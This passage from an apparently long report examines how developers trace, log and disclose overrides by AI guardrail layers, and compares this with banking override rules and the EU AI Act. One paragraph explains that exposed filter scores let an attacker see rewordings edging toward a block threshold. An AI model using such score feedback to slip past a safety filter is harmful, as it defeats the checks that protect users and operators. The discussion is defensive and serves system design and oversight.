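To decide whether to keep a layer, the developer needs only the full system's results with and without it. Removing A would lower accuracy by 2 points (85 − 83), and removing B would lower it by 1 (85 − 84). If B costs more to run than one point of accuracy is worth, the developer should remove it. B's Shapley credit of 2 points would overstate the loss, because A would make up for half of B's contribution.

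The answer applies only to removing one layer at a time. The two separate losses add up to 3 points, but removing both layers would lose 5, so a developer who tested each layer only separately would underestimate the loss from removing both.

When layers depend on each other, the Shapley value can understate the loss from removing one. Suppose one layer marks doubtful answers and another rewrites the marked ones. Neither improves accuracy alone, but together they raise it by 5 points. The Shapley value assigns 2.5 points to each, yet removing either would lose all 5. Such averages are useful for dividing a budget or a bonus between teams, but they are a poor guide to what will happen when a layer is switched off.

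A developer can usually trace a single error by switching off one layer and replaying the case. If the answer becomes right, and stays right over several replays, the layer was necessary for the error. The test fails when two layers would each have caused the error alone. If two filters both flag a harmless question, for example, switching off either one leaves the other to block it, so neither appears necessary. The developer has to switch off both together or look up both verdicts in the record. Many systems stop at the first block, so the second filter never runs and has no verdict to look up. The developer can get the missing verdicts by running the remaining filters on blocked requests afterwards.

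A developer can test whether the recorded reason for a filter's decision was the real one by removing one sentence from the text and rerunning the filter. Forecasters can't rerun last month without the slogan, which is why Doherty doubts that a stairstep report can separate insight from luck.

Errors are harder to trace in conversations than in answers to single questions because the effect of a layer can persist. If a user returns to Fable after a fallback, the classifier may flag the next message too, since the original request is still part of the conversation. Attributing each answer separately to the model or a layer would miss this connection. The developer needs an identifier that links a conversation's records, and may have to replay the conversation from the first override.

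### Privacy and storage

A full record can expose the text a layer was meant to hide. When Bedrock replaces a customer's name with a tag, the trace still contains the name, both in the original answer and in the list of matches. AWS warns developers to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it apart from ordinary logs. Blocked text can also appear in readable form in a different log unless the developer turns that log off, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*.

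Other providers leave text out unless the developer asks for it. OpenTelemetry makes the fields for questions and answers optional and attaches a warning about personal data. Microsoft likewise records the text before and after a guardrail only if the developer turns this on. These defaults protect users, but a developer who starts investigating after the first serious complaint may find only verdicts, without the text.

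As a compromise, a developer can keep verdicts for every case but store the text separately, for a shorter time, and let only a few people read it. A developer can also use a *hash*, a short code computed from a text, to check whether a layer changed an answer without storing the answer. Anthropic uses hashes in this way to recognise a conversation that has already fallen back. But a hash can't be used to judge whether a change was an improvement.

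Storing less text also saves money, though less than one might expect. Suppose a product handles a million requests a day and keeps four versions of each text, at 4 kilobytes per version. The full archive grows by 16 gigabytes a day, or nearly 6 terabytes a year. If layers override 5% of cases, and the developer keeps the text only for those and for a random 1% of the rest, the total falls to about 1 gigabyte a day. The developer needs the random sample because it would otherwise have no text for errors that every layer let through. For many companies, privacy risk will be a better reason to store less text than storage cost.

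### How much to tell the user

Detailed reasons help honest users correct a mistake, and they can help attackers in the same way. A score is especially useful to an attacker. Suppose a filter blocks everything above 0.80, and an attacker's rewordings score 0.95, 0.88 and 0.82. All three fail, but the attacker can see from the falling scores that the changes are working. An attacker who sees only refusals can't tell this until an attempt succeeds.

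Providers limit this in different ways. Kong's gateway leaves the guardrail's name out of its error message by default. Anthropic gives a broad category for a refusal but no score. It also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, because an attacker who needs thousands of attempts has to pay for them. The charge applies in three categories where Anthropic measures few false positives, so few honest users should face it.

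A developer can keep the full record internally and give the user a short reason with a request number. A user who thinks the filter was wrong can quote the number, and staff can look up the filter's version, score and threshold. This works when the developer runs the filter. A company that builds on Fable receives only the category, so it can tell that a classifier intervened but has to ask Anthropic why.

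## What records of overrides do banks and regulators require?

Bank supervisors require records of overrides partly because an override can reduce the capital a bank needs. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Under the Basel framework, a set of international standards that countries write into their own laws, a bank may get permission to estimate its borrowers' risk with its own models. It then needs more capital for riskier borrowers. If staff could move borrowers into safer grades without a record, the bank could hold less capital while taking the same risks.

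### Overriding one score or a whole estimate

A *credit-score override* changes the decision about one applicant. Suppose a lender's system approves everyone who scores at least 600. An officer might approve an applicant with 580 whose score doesn't yet reflect the recent repayment of a large debt. The Open Risk Manual calls this a *low-side override*. Refusing an applicant with 650 would be a *high-side override*. Officers can also override the risk grade that a model gives an existing borrower.

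A *post-model adjustment* changes a model's estimate for a whole group of loans. Suppose a model predicts that a bank will lose £50 million on its business loans. The model was fitted to data from years when energy was cheap, and energy prices have just doubled, so managers add £5 million to the estimate. If the bank then loses £53 million, the adjustment reduced the error from £3 million to £2 million, so its value added is £1 million.

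Most AI guardrails are closer to the second kind. Somebody decides once how a filter should work, and the filter then acts on thousands of cases.

### Basel and EU rules for overridden ratings

The Basel rules on internal ratings (Bank for International Settlements [BIS], 2022) accept human judgement because models use only part of the available information. Staff who combine a model's result with their own judgement must consider all the important information that the model left out. This requirement applies Meehl's broken-leg argument, but it doesn't stop staff from counting a factor twice, as many US probation officers did.

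A bank that uses model-based ratings must monitor cases in which a person overrode the rating, left out a variable or altered an input. It must name the staff responsible for approving overrides and track the performance of the overridden cases separately. The rule needs to cover inputs because an officer who is not allowed to change a rating could instead change the income figure used to calculate it. Similarly, a layer that rewrites the prompt in an AI product can change the output without editing it directly. European guidelines also list input and output overrides separately, according to Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017).

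An invented example shows why separate tracking matters. Officers move 400 companies from grade C, where 4% of borrowers default each year, to grade B, where 2% do. Over the next year, 14 of the 400 default:

| Companies in grade B | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed there by the model | 4,000 | 80 | 2.0% |
| Moved there by officers | 400 | 14 | 3.5% |
| All | 4,400 | 94 | 2.1% |

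Although the overall rate of 2.1% looks normal, the separate figures suggest that the officers were mostly wrong, because the companies they moved defaulted almost as often as the model had predicted. If the true rate were 2%, there would be only about a 3% chance of 14 or more defaults among 400 companies.

The bank can make this comparison only if it knows the original grade. The Basel rule on overrides doesn't explicitly require banks to keep that grade. But a separate rule requires them to keep a rating history for borrowers that are companies, governments or other banks, including dates, the key data and the person or model responsible. Banks must also record when and how borrowers defaulted.

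Someone who doesn't directly benefit from the loan must complete or approve these ratings, and the bank must renew them at least once a year. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) similarly requires risk managers to review overrides by the business side before they take effect, and it prohibits banks from ignoring a model because its results are commercially disappointing.

EU law goes further than Basel by requiring banks to analyse how overridden cases perform for each person who made the overrides. The requirement is in Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes on its question-and-answer site. This analysis could identify officers with poor judgement, but an officer will often have made too few overrides for it to do so reliably. For example, if an officer overrides 50 ratings a year for borrowers who each have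 a 2% chance of default, the expected number of defaults is one, but chance alone would produce two or more in about one year in four.

Lenders can track how low-side overrides perform, but when an officer refuses an applicant, they can't observe how that applicant would have performed (the selective labels problem). FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides approve a small share of those applicants to find out. Stripe similarly releases a few suspicious payments. FICO, which sells credit-scoring products, also advises lenders to eliminate vague reason codes such as "miscellaneous", because they make it impossible to tell which kinds of override work.

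### UK rules for adjusting a model's estimates

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has the most detailed expectations for post-model adjustments. Its *SS1/23* (2023) covers UK banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* explains that the PRA extended the same standards to these banks' stress-testing models in April 2026.

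Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, banks should show decision-makers the model's results with and without each adjustment. They should also document why they made the adjustment, how to calculate it and when to reduce or remove it. If an adjustment is used for a long time, the bank should revalidate the model and work to fix it. An independent reviewer should check the reasoning and data behind the adjustment and look for the underlying weakness in the model.

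In the energy example, the bank would report both the £50 million before the adjustment and the £55 million after it. It might plan to remove the extra £5 million once it has refitted the model to data that include high energy prices. If the adjustment were still there after a year, the bank's validators would examine the model. The PRA doesn't set an expiry date for adjustments, so the bank has to choose this time limit itself.

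Two other expectations would be useful for systems with several layers. If one model's output feeds another, the bank should assess how an adjustment to the first affects the second. And if the bank keeps making the same adjustment, it should consider whether the model's design is at fault.

In *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA changed its draft to acknowledge that adjustments are an important tool for managing risk, and it does not regard them as a sign of bad practice.

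### Do the adjustments improve loss estimates?

Rules that require banks to justify and review adjustments don't show that the adjustments help. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025) reports on a PRA review of auditors' written reports on how banks account for expected losses. The PRA found that model risk was still elevated because of economic and political uncertainty, and it urged banks to question how well their processes respond to changing risks. Such uncertainty is a reason to consider adjusting a model, but it doesn't show that the adjusted estimates were closer to the eventual losses.

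Banks that follow the PRA's expectations have both estimates on record, so they can compare each with actual losses. They may still need many years to tell with confidence which is more accurate. A bank that makes quarterly estimates for ten groups of loans collects 40 comparisons a year, but one recession affects all ten groups, so these carry much less information than 40 independent comparisons would. Some managers may also deliberately add a safety margin, which makes an estimate less accurate on average even when the margin serves its purpose. The PRA expects banks to justify such caution.

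The mixed results of adjusting sales forecasts are a reason to make the comparison rather than assume that adjustments help.

### SR 11-7 is no longer in force

American banks worked for 15 years under guidance that the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7 and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued as a bulletin. OCC (2011) advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track their performance. It said that the model often needed revision if overrides were frequent or consistently improved the results. It also recommended comparing forecasts from both the original and the adjusted model with actual outcomes, which is essentially a value-added calculation.

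On April 17, 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance has no passage on tracking overrides. It mentions overlays, another name for post-model adjustments, as one remedy for a model that no longer performs well, and it recommends comparing model outputs with real outcomes. Under the guidance, supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

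The new guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software. It therefore would not cover a bank's chatbot or a list of banned words that filters the chatbot's answers, and it probably would not cover the lender's bankruptcy rule in the first section. Banks have to choose their own controls for such tools. The OCC expects the agencies to ask soon for information about how banks use AI, so this may change.

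The UK approach is broader. The PRA's expectations apply to all types of model, including those that use AI (PRA, 2025). The PRA also asks banks to consider applying them to complex decision rules that have a large effect on the business. It expects clearly documented controls even for a simple one-line bankruptcy rule.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers many industries besides banking and sets stricter duties for *high-risk* systems, including those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, postponed them. For stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, they now apply from December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they apply from August 2, 2028, according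 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026.

Three duties in the Act as adopted in 2024 bear on overrides:

| Duty | What the Act requires of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The people in charge can understand its limits and can disregard, override or reverse its output |
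| Accuracy (Article 15) | It is accurate enough for its purpose throughout its life, and its instructions state how accurate it is |

Providers and business users generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for credit decisions, since a borrower can default years after getting a loan.

The Act's oversight duty requires that a person *can* override the system, while Basel requires the bank to find out how overridden cases turn out. Being able to override a system helps when it fails, as one did in Allegheny County, but most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm. An oversight rule without a check on results could therefore protect bad overrides as well as good ones.

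### Does the AI Act cover filters and rewrites?

The duties for high-risk systems apply to the whole system, not just the model. If a credit product includes a rule that replaces the model's score, the rule is most naturally read as part of the system. The stated accuracy should then describe the final output, and the logs should record when the rule replaced a score.

However, the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep the base output. A provider might log only "refused under rule 12" and argue that this is enough, but that record wouldn't show whether the model would have approved the applicant. Technical standards could settle the question, but they are late. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

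Most general chatbots are not high-risk, so these logging duties don't apply to their filters. The duties would apply to a similar filter in a tool that ranks job applicants.

Since August 2025, separate duties under the Act have applied to *general-purpose models*, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes filters on inputs and outputs among its examples of ways to reduce risk, so a developer who relies on a filter has a reason to show that it stops dangerous requests. But the duties don't require developers to record each override or count the harmless requests blocked by mistake.

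### The rules compared

| Rules | Must the original output be kept? | Must someone give a reason? | Must someone check later performance? | Must the override expire or be reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Implied by the rating history | Written guidelines, but not a reason for each case | Yes, separately for overridden cases | Yearly renewal of company ratings |
| EU capital rules, Article 172(3) | Implied | Banks document each override and when staff may make one | Yes, including by person | No expiry |
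| UK, SS1/23 | Yes, results with and without the adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes, with criteria for removal and triggers for review |
| US, 2011 to April 2026 | Implied by the comparison with outcomes | Yes | Yes | No expiry, but frequent overrides suggest revising the model |
| US, since April 2026 | Not specified | Only for changes to customised vendor models | Only as part of general checks | General monitoring only |
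| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not explicitly | No | For the whole system, not for overrides separately | No |

In the table, only the UK expectations explicitly address all four points. The rules also differ in how binding they are. Article 172(3) legally binds EU banks, the UK supervisor expects banks to follow SS1/23, and American banks may disregard the 2026 guidance without criticism.

### Should AI developers copy the banking rules?

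iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026) summarises an Alan Turing Institute report on how financial firms could adapt the banking rules SR 11-7 and SS1/23 to generative AI. The report identifies several complications, including models that outside vendors run, outputs that are not numbers, and systems that keep changing. US regulators withdrew SR 11-7 a few months later, so the British text, SS1/23, is now the better starting point.

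The best argument for copying the UK rules is that a layer can easily stay in place after the reason for adding it is gone. Anthropic, for example, narrowed Fable 5's biology filter about two months after launch. Under a rule like the PRA's, a developer would have to state at launch what evidence would justify narrowing such a filter and what would trigger a review. The developer would also have to report results with and without the filter, so customers could see how much of a product's performance depends on the filter.

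Under the 2011 US banking guidance, overrides that consistently helped were often a sign that the model needed revision. This principle transfers less well to AI systems than the others do. It fits the system prompt that Anthropic used to improve Fable 5's answers about self-harm, because the company planned to fix the problem through training in later models. The biology filter is different because Anthropic wants selected researchers to have the abilities that the filter withholds from the public. Even if the filter works well, that is no reason to remove those abilities from the model.

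The procedure for individual credit ratings, where a named person approves each change, would be unworkable at high volume. If a product handles a million requests a day and its layers override 5% of them, spending one minute justifying each override would take 833 hours a day, the work of about 100 full-time staff. Volume is a much smaller problem for the procedure for post-model adjustments, because a developer could justify and review each layer once, then have the software record which version acted on each request. The PRA expects a more intensive review for adjustments that have a larger effect.

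Privacy is harder to deal with, because a bank needs a borrower's financial history to manage the loan, but a chatbot company may have no other reason to keep a conversation about someone's illness or marriage. Storing text for only a sample of cases would reduce the risk but make some complaints impossible to investigate.

The most serious objection is that chatbot filters rarely have an outcome like a default. Banks must define default in advance, so they can count how many overridden borrowers meet the definition. For a blocked request, a developer usually has only experts' grades of a replayed answer. A rule for AI products could still require developers to report how often experts agree with a layer's decisions, if they also publish the grading instructions and don't present the result as a count of harms prevented.

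The PRA expects banks to hold vendors' models to the same standards as their own and to monitor them using the bank's own results. But a bank that uses Fable 5 through the API, with the vendor's filters attached, gets at most a broad category for each refusal, so it could not review the reasons for a block as it would for an override by its own staff. It would need the vendor to disclose more, either by contract or because a regulator required it.
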